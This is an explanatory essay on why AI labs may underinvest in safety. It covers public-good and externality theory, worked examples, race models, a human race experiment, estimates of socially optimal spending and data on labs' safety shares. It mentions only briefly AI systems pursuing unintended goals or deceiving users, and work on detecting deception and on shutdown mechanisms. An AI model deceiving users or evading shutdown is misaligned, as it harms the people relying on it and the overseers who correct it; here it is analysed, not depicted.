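# AI safety as an underprovided public good: why labs may underinvest

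## In what sense is AI safety a public good, and why would a lab supply too little of it?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or a system's pursuit of something its makers never intended. A handful of companies, known as labs, develop the most capable systems and mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on safety. Economists have a standard reason to expect them to spend too little. A lab that makes a catastrophe less likely pays the whole cost, while nearly all of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing, including its competitors.

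Labs can underinvest in safety relative to either of two benchmarks. The joint optimum is the level of safety spending that would maximise the labs' combined payoff, ignoring harm to everyone else. The social optimum is the level someone would choose if they counted everyone's gains and losses. The distinction matters because labs would gain from reaching the joint optimum, but going on to the social optimum would cost them money.

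### Externalities, public goods and free riders

An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people and is not reflected in what that person pays or earns. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts large externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in an economy. Vaccination has a positive externality because it also protects people who are not vaccinated. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate a negative one with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who had no part in the sale, as well as the driver who bought the car.

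A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives a firework display and the metric system as examples. One more spectator at a firework display takes nothing away from the others, and the organisers cannot stop people who did not pay from watching. A loaf of bread fails both tests, so it is a private good. A toll road is what economists call a club good, because many drivers can use it at once but the owner can turn away anyone who does not pay.

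Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. If a town funds its fireworks through donations, each resident can reason that the show will be much the same with or without their ten dollars, so the town raises too little. Chin adds that many public goods cost money today but bring benefits much later, and people tend to give the present too much weight.

### What the phrase "AI safety" covers

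People use the phrase for at least four things, and the argument about public goods applies to them very unequally.

The most familiar is a model's reliability for the people who pay for it. Suppose a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website and the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a better model, and a firm that does not pay does not get one. That is largely a private good. The chatbot comes from Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a model of everyday errors as a commercial matter between an AI provider and its business customers, which expressly leaves out catastrophic risk. (Even there the provider may spend too little, because it collects only part of what its safety work is worth to the customers.)

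An AI system can also be perfectly reliable for the customer while harming everyone else. Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish in *Aligned with Whom?* between direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, where it also takes account of everyone its actions affect. They imagine a social network whose recommendation system maximises the time users spend on the site, as its operator intended, but also makes politics more polarised. Customers will pay for direct alignment, but no customer has much reason to pay for a system that also takes account of its effects on others.

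A safety finding that a lab keeps to itself is a different sort of good, because the lab can exclude others from using it. If its researchers work out how to detect that a model is deceiving its users, a second lab could apply the method without taking anything from the first, but the first lab can keep the method secret. That secrecy tends not to last. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) observes that patents and similar protections restrict such knowledge only temporarily, and that researchers in the field have been used to posting papers and code openly.

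A safety finding becomes a public good in the textbook sense once a lab publishes it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likens AI safety research to basic research: the costs are fixed and upfront, and much of the value goes to people who did not fund it. This is the usual argument for public research grants.

Most of the argument, though, is about the absence of catastrophe. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh calls the survival of the species a global public good. No one can buy a private share of it or be left out of it. Leigh argues that AI companies therefore gain privately from spending on more capable systems, while the gains from spending on safety go largely to society.

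Blomquist and colleagues think the label "public good" fits the outcome of safety work much better than the means of achieving it. Computing power, research money and specialists are all rival, since a researcher hired by one lab is unavailable to another. Guidelines for handling an incident can circulate freely, but the expertise to put them into practice is scarce and concentrated in a few institutions. They also argue that safety and capability overlap. Research on making a system reliable, or on supervising systems that are hard for people to check, often makes the system more useful as well, which gives a lab a commercial reason to do the work but keep the results private. Other work, such as testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, is easier to separate from capability. If so, the shortfall should be worst in this second group, because the work does little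 to improve a lab's product.

The same authors worry about the political effects of calling safety a public good. Treating it as everyone's concern may obscure the responsibility of the few labs and states with real leverage over it, and a company that expects to have to give its findings away may be less willing to pay for them. These are reasons to use the term carefully, but they don't change who benefits when the risk of catastrophe falls.

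### A worked example

An invented case makes the size of the problem easier to see. There is no racing in it: no lab gains anything by finishing ahead of another. Three labs are worth $1 trillion each, everyone else has $97 trillion at stake, and a catastrophe would destroy the lot. Let X be what the three labs together spend on safety, in billions of dollars. The probability of catastrophe is

10% × e^(−X/10)

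so it starts at 10%, falls to 3.7% after the first $10 billion and to about 1.4% after the next $10 billion. Each further billion removes roughly a tenth of whatever risk is left. To a spender, that billion is therefore worth a tenth of the remaining risk multiplied by the losses the spender cares about. It pays to continue until this value drops to $1 billion, which happens when the risk left equals $10 billion divided by the stake. Everything then depends on whose stake goes into the sum.

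| Whose losses count | Stake | Total safety spending | Risk left | Expected loss to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's | $1 trillion | $23 billion | 1% | $1 trillion |
| All three labs' (joint optimum) | $3 trillion | $34 billion | 0.33% | $333 billion |
| Everyone's (social optimum) | $100 trillion | $69 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion |

If a lab sees the other two already spending $23 billion between them, another billion from it would lower the risk by slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point. The lab has $1 trillion at stake, so that reduction is worth slightly less than $1 billion to it, and it adds nothing. The same billion would be worth nearly $3 billion to the three labs together and about $95 billion to the world. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium determines total spending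 but not how the labs split it. One lab may pay for everything, or each may pay a third.

Adding more labs would not fix the shortfall. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian proves for this kind of problem that adding identical contributors does not change their total effort but raises the total that would be best for the group. With ten such labs instead of three, spending would still stop at $23 billion, while the labs' joint optimum would rise to $46 billion.

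In the example, closing the first gap, from $23 billion to $34 billion, would cut the world's expected loss by two thirds and leave the labs about $9 billion better off as a group, so in principle they could agree on it among themselves. Closing the second, from $34 billion to $69 billion, would cut the expected loss by a further $323 billion but leave the labs about $25 billion worse off, so they would not agree to it if they considered only their own interests.

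In this example, the labs spend too little on safety even though, as people often point out, their owners and staff would die in the catastrophe too. The example already assumes that each lab stands to lose everything it has, which is why spending reaches $23 billion rather than zero. Spending stops there because each lab weighs only its own $1 trillion loss, a hundredth of what is at stake. Suppose the people running one lab care so much about their own lives and families that its stake doubles to $2 trillion. That lab would raise total spending to $30 billion and cut the risk to 0.5%. The other two, which would have accepted a 1% risk, would then spend nothing. Varian finds more generally that whoever has the most to gain per dollar of effort contributes everything. Total spending of $30 billion is still less than half of what society would choose.

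The gap would close if a lab's leaders gave strangers' losses the same weight as their own. Some leaders probably do this to some extent. Askell and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that companies care only about profit, but they say they don't find this plausible and mean it as a worst case.

The example also simplifies by assuming that a billion dollars does the same good whichever lab spends it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to many public goods do not simply add up. Varian shows three cases using city walls. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total effort, as in the example. It depends on the weakest link if attackers will come over the lowest point, and on the best shot if there are several walls and only the highest matters. Hirshleifer's own illustration of the weakest link, as Kovenock and Roberson retell it, was a round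 island whose residents each build a stretch of dike, so the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected.

Blomquist and colleagues find three kinds of public good in AI safety. Shared standards for assessing systems come from accumulated effort. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, would take only one team. An unsafe system built anywhere could endanger everyone, so the level of protection against that danger depends on the least careful developer.

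In the weakest-link case, a lab that skimps on its stretch of dike cannot lean on its neighbours, because it lowers its own protection. In Varian's model of this case, identical builders can therefore reach the best outcome for the group with no free riding. But if all the others are careless, extra care by one builder achieves nothing, so carelessness by everyone is also an equilibrium. When builders differ, the one with the least to gain per dollar limits everyone to its own level. Varian's model also assumes that everyone behind the dike helps to build it, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no part in making AI safe. So when the weakest link determines safety, the gap between what one lab would choose and what is best for the labs jointly may shrink or vanish, but the gap between what is best for the labs and what is best for society remains.

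*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that free riding is far less common than the traditional theory predicts. In its experiments, as expected, subjects free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. A lab that contributes nothing is best treated as a limiting case, though it is unclear how far the behaviour of experimental subjects carries over to a company's board.

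### Customers, courts and regulators

Drug companies also put strangers at risk and gain a great deal from being early to market, yet they do not generally skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to customers, liability law and regulation, each of which makes a firm bear some of the losses it would otherwise impose on others. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous pay less for it or go elsewhere. Courts make the firm compensate those it injures. Regulators set requirements in advance and fine firms that ignore them. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, a firm would spend the socially optimal amount on the safety of its products. Askell and colleagues doubt that the three forces are as strong for AI.

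Customers can't reward a lab for safety they can't assess. Few buyers could judge the safety of the software in an airliner, and a large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is even harder to judge because its own developers struggle to explain its outputs. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor test if the first serious failure may be irreversible. Labs may also misjudge the danger, and a lab that is overconfident about its system will spend too little on safety even by its own standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers published in February 2026, developers still cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Tests before release often fail to predict what happens afterward, and much of what labs do know remains proprietary.

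Many of the people whom AI may harm are not its customers. When a court system buys software to estimate which defendants are likely to reoffend, its errors harm the defendants. Microsoft, which sells facial recognition, asked for regulation of it. Askell and colleagues explain that a company might do this because safeguards against misuse cost money that it may never earn back without liability or rules. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that no single firm could be held responsible for them. Future generations are the extreme case because they can't boycott a product or sue its maker.

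Liability is especially weak against large harms because a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a lab worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, the last $9 trillion makes no difference to its owners, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. In the worked example, the catastrophe already takes everything the lab owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds no further deterrent. For smaller harms, the problem is proving the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how hard it is to trace an injury to one design choice when a developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user all contributed to it.

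Askell and colleagues' 2019 account of regulation is partly out of date. It said that hardly any rules aimed at AI existed, but the European Union has since adopted a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and several jurisdictions have set up schemes for transparency and incident reporting. These measures are so new that it is uncertain how well they work. The older difficulties also remain. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge that is mostly held inside the companies, and companies can move to a country with looser rules. The best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years. For instance, some rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to gain capability by using more computing power when the model runs.

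Rapid progress weakens all three forces. Askell and colleagues consider a case in which one lab leaps years ahead of the rest in a single step. The value of that lead would come from what the system could do to competitors or the resources it could seize, and would depend little on customers who reward careful firms. Courts would help only if they could still enforce a judgment after the accident. Such a jump was speculative in 2019, and they treat it as a hypothesis. But they add that fast, continuous progress could have much the same effect, because law and regulation might still arrive too late.

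## How does racing against rivals widen the gap?

In the worked example, safety cost money, and no lab gained anything by finishing ahead of another. When finishing first is valuable, precautions also set a lab back in the race, so it may skip precautions it would otherwise have taken.

### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) provides the standard model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

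A larger µ makes skill count for more relative to risk-taking. If µ is 2, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is half the distance between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity and is unrelated to the e in the worked example. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

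Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that researchers can know what resources they have without knowing how hard AI is to build. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team trim its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival lifts its expected payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of es, so the trim is worth εes/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Trimming stops paying when the gain equals the cost:

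s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble the most. The overall risk of disaster is

1 − (µ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is less than en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

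If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, ∆. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its own safety lower than the leader's by more than ∆. It would then expect less than s − ∆, where losing would have given it s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s falls to ∆/e, so that is the safety level the leader chooses (or 1, if ∆/e is higher). The risk of disaster is

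1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

With µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, partly because the leader's average lead shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five is rarely weak.

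More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more. I wouldn't rely on this result, because it assumes that the competitor with the highest score is certain to win.

 

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race partly decided by luck, where a better score improves a competitor's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are nearly level and cut safety to win. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, except when a small lead nearly decides the race. They also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more these matter relative to the winner's.

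Nobody outside the race has anything at stake in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The shortfall is therefore a shortfall by the teams' own standard. If all of them moved to complete safety together, every score would fall by the same amount and each team would keep its chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) writes a team's expected payoff as

(1 − risk of disaster) × (1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n)

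With five teams, e = 1 and no information, this is 0.08 per team in the race and 0.20 under complete safety. The teams lose 60% of what they could have had, not counting any harm to the public, and no team can prevent this loss alone.

### More firms, and racing at a loss

Adding identical labs left total safety spending unchanged without a race, but adding firms to a race can make matters worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

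They also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers helps explain this apparent paradox. In it, four firms race for a prize worth 10, each would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and the race has a 30% chance of causing one. Each firm has a 17.5% chance of winning safely, which is worth 1.75, and an expected loss of 3 from catastrophe, so racing is worth −1.25 to it. But if one firm stays out and the other three still race, the chance of catastrophe is 28%, so that firm expects to lose 2.8 and can win nothing. All four therefore race, even though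 they would all prefer that nobody did.

Giving every firm more to spend always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a similar result for rival states. They deploy even when the expected value is negative, because a catastrophe that would hit both sides equally doesn't affect the choice between deploying and waiting.

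### Separating the shared danger from the prize

A racing lab has two reasons to hurry that the labs as a group do not have. It ignores the danger its speed creates for the other labs, and it gains by beating them. The economist Li Gan tries to measure the two separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three labs during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a fixed 5% of its computing power into safety research and divides the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning it.

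Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. But a slower lab also spends more months exposed to the risks of the models it already has.

Gan's central quantity is a hurdle: how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The unit is cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe month by month. (A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 139%. The sum can exceed 100% because each month's risk assumes that nothing has gone wrong so far.)

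Suppose a binding rule sets the pace for every lab. A month's delay then costs the labs 0.25% of their payoff because the money comes later. One of them still wins the prize, so the delay causes no other loss to the group. They should accept the delay if it removes at least 0.25% of hazard.

A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. It therefore wants three times as much safety in return for the same delay, which raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75% a month. The lab also gains from beating its rivals. Arriving a month earlier adds about 1.7 percentage points to its one-in-three chance of the prize, which is worth 2.5% of its expected payoff. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger, this gain adds three times as much, or 7.5 percentage points, to the hurdle. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the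 hurdle under a common rule.

| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only (each lab counts all the danger it adds) | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared danger only (no reward for speed) | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common rule they would take 69 months.

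The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the labs are made to count all the danger. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Making the labs count all the danger first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

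Gan's common rule is the labs' joint optimum, so it leaves out everyone else's losses. Racing pushes labs further below that optimum. Because some lab wins the prize at any pace, racing doesn't change the joint optimum, the social optimum, or the distance between them.

The numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. More importantly, Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5% is the remainder that discounting and the shared danger don't explain, so it isn't evidence of how fiercely real labs compete.

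The split also depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. Below about 12%, discounting and the shared danger would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those figures do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's. If the danger is modest, more of the gap comes from labs ignoring each other's losses and less from the contest.

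Labs in this model can hurry but cannot cut their safety budgets, because safety research always gets 5%. The model therefore measures haste and leaves out the other ways a lab can take too little care.

### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a simplified AI race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2 or 2.4 depending on the rival's choice, compared with 0.6 or 1 for Safe. The game ran for at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

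A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, neither preregistered prediction held up. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The 90% result is surprising because, in a simplified version of the game, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe at 60% and with Safe at 90%.

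The findings about racing come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Players whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing it themselves. In the regression planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, this effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but the result is significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, falling behind was, if anything, associated with less Unsafe play.

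The experiment is decent evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but weak evidence for anything beyond that. Every player had a rival, so it could not compare risk-taking in a race with risk-taking outside one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment also did not test whether players would ignore a danger they shared.

### If arriving first is worth little

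All the race models depend on a reward for speed, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may be small. A company that enters a market late can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case, which assumes that the leader has at least a moderate advantage. They add that AI development may have no finish line, in which case labs would hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them was small.

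Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI. Users generate data that improves the model, a lab's best models help it build the next ones, and customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. But competition can also cause delay in their model of two firms, each of which chooses between releasing a system now and testing it first. If the two systems are likely to share the same faults, each firm can learn about its own system from the other's release. When testing is poor at finding those faults, both may wait for the other to go first, and they release later than would be best for the two of them together. A larger first-mover advantage pushes them toward releasing too early instead.

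That reason for waiting is weaker for the worst dangers. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, but a lab learns nothing useful from a rival's accident if it does not survive that accident.

The race argument weakens as the first-mover advantage shrinks. In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and removing the contest lowers it to 12%. That is still twice the risk under a common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger it poses to the others. The labs in the worked example underinvested in safety for the same reason, even though there was no prize for speed.

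## How large is the shortfall, and do labs in fact underinvest?

Measuring the shortfall requires knowing how much society should spend on AI safety and how much labs actually spend. Economists have tried to estimate the first amount, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Only fragmentary data are available on what labs spend.

### What society should spend

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a virus with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) observes that many experts think advanced AI is at least that dangerous, and asks how much it would be worth paying to reduce the danger.

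The answer is to keep spending until the last dollar does only as much good as a dollar of ordinary consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, this happens when

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure. He takes the risk to be 1%. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. So the right-hand side is

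0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and s is also about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the danger arrives after ten years, and the chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

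Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. These results ignore future generations. If future people together count as much as everyone alive today, his baseline estimate rises to 29.5% of GDP.

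These figures look too high, because the model appears to count only one year's cost of a ten-year programme. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person at Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The trouble is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending in decades. The 1.8% has the same problem. It comes to about $1,000 per person in total, which is 0.18% of consumption a year if people spread it over a decade. (Jones does spread the cost in his introduction, where a willingness to pay $100,000 becomes about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years.)

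Correcting this in the ten-year model has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the 15.8% figure applies to a risk of 10%, not 1%. The table shows the best annual spending as a share of GDP after the correction.

| Chance of extinction with no spending | If a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk | If it would remove 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
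| 10% | 15.8% | 6.9% |

Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10% depending on the question. At those levels, spending well over 1% of GDP still makes sense. If the risk is 1%, it depends on how much the money would achieve, which nobody knows. Jones's baseline assumes the United States would have to spend about $29 trillion to remove a quarter of the total risk, whereas in the earlier worked example the first $10 billion removed almost two thirds of it.

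Jones models one representative person who both pays for safety and receives the benefit, so that person has nobody to free ride on and no rival to beat. The paper therefore offers a benchmark for the social optimum, at least for people alive today, but doesn't show what firms do. Jones also says that we are very likely underinvesting and that the labs' actions have huge externalities. Those judgments are reasonable, but the model doesn't test them.

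One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic, one of the leading labs, would spend close to $40 billion a year on computing for all purposes, not only safety.

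### What labs devote to safety

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, where safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that the public should be able to see how labs divide their computing power. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company as saying it chose this measure because computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

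If all of Anthropic's $10 billion for the quarter had gone to research, 6% would be $600 million. The real amount must be lower, since some of the money pays for serving customers. But the 6% share may understate the effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't directly measure the work that goes into safety (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The share also leaves out salaries and covers only one week at one lab.

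Whether 6% is too little depends on how far a larger share would reduce risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, extends the race model, which focuses on speed, by examining where extra computing power for safety should come from. In the baseline, taking it from customers, and taking most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Taking some from capability research as well improves either result by less than one percentage point. These results come from a model with assumed risks, but they show how a lab could miss a large reduction in risk that it could achieve without slowing its research.

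Headcounts give a lower share. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) published what she called a rough estimate of the labs' safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Safety staff ranged from about 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI.

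It is unclear who counted as safety staff. The count might include only people who study deception in models, or also people who try to break models before release and people who remove abusive accounts. A count of full-time staff also misses engineers who spend part of their week on safety. The 11,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of research staff could be much higher.

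A third approach is to count what labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. It used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The fitted trends showed safety's share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

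I put little weight on the Anthropic result because the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment site, where it publishes much of its safety research, and the fall might only mean that its product teams had started to write more. The shares are also unreliable. Labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, which makes safety look like a bigger part of their research than it is. But DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. The count also gives a short announcement the same weight as a year-long project.

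Finally, in the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority than it did, which is evidence that people who know the technology see a shortfall. However, they were judging society's priorities in general, not any lab's budget, and it is easy for people to want more of something when they aren't told what they would have to give up for it.

None of these figures measures the gap. They use different definitions, and shares of computing power, staff and publications can't be added together or converted into dollars. Budgets are mostly private. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed with the US securities regulator to sell shares, but American accounting rules only require companies to report total research spending, not the portion spent on safety. A share is also a poor guide to whether spending is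 adequate. Anthropic's bill for computing power has been growing fourfold a year, so spending a constant 6% of it on safety would mean quadrupling safety spending each year, and the danger might be growing faster or slower than that. Above all, the socially optimal level of spending depends on the risk, and the estimates in the table above range from zero to 15.8% of GDP depending on what one believes about that risk.

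A cruder test doesn't need a total. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion, so another $1 billion of safety work is worth buying if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. A lab worth $1 trillion that counts only its own losses would need a reduction of at least one in 1,000 to justify the same spending. Three such labs deciding together would need one in 3,000. Society should want any $1 billion project that lowers the risk by between one in 3.4 million and one in 1,000, but a lab deciding alone would turn it down. It would be surprising if no such projects existed, which is a good reason to think that profit-seeking labs fall short of the social optimum. The test doesn't measure the shortfall, and it is weaker for a lab whose leaders care about more than the lab's value.

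### The case that safety pays

Labs have a commercial reason to spend on safety because customers leave products that fail them. Tsoy analyzes the everyday version of this argument and finds that competition can push some firms to spend more on safety than is best for their industry.

In the model, an AI provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains over the fee with each of its business customers, which can add safety training of their own. Finally, the businesses compete for sales. Accidents cost them money, so a business with safer AI has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Because the industry as a whole doesn't gain from those sales, each business invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

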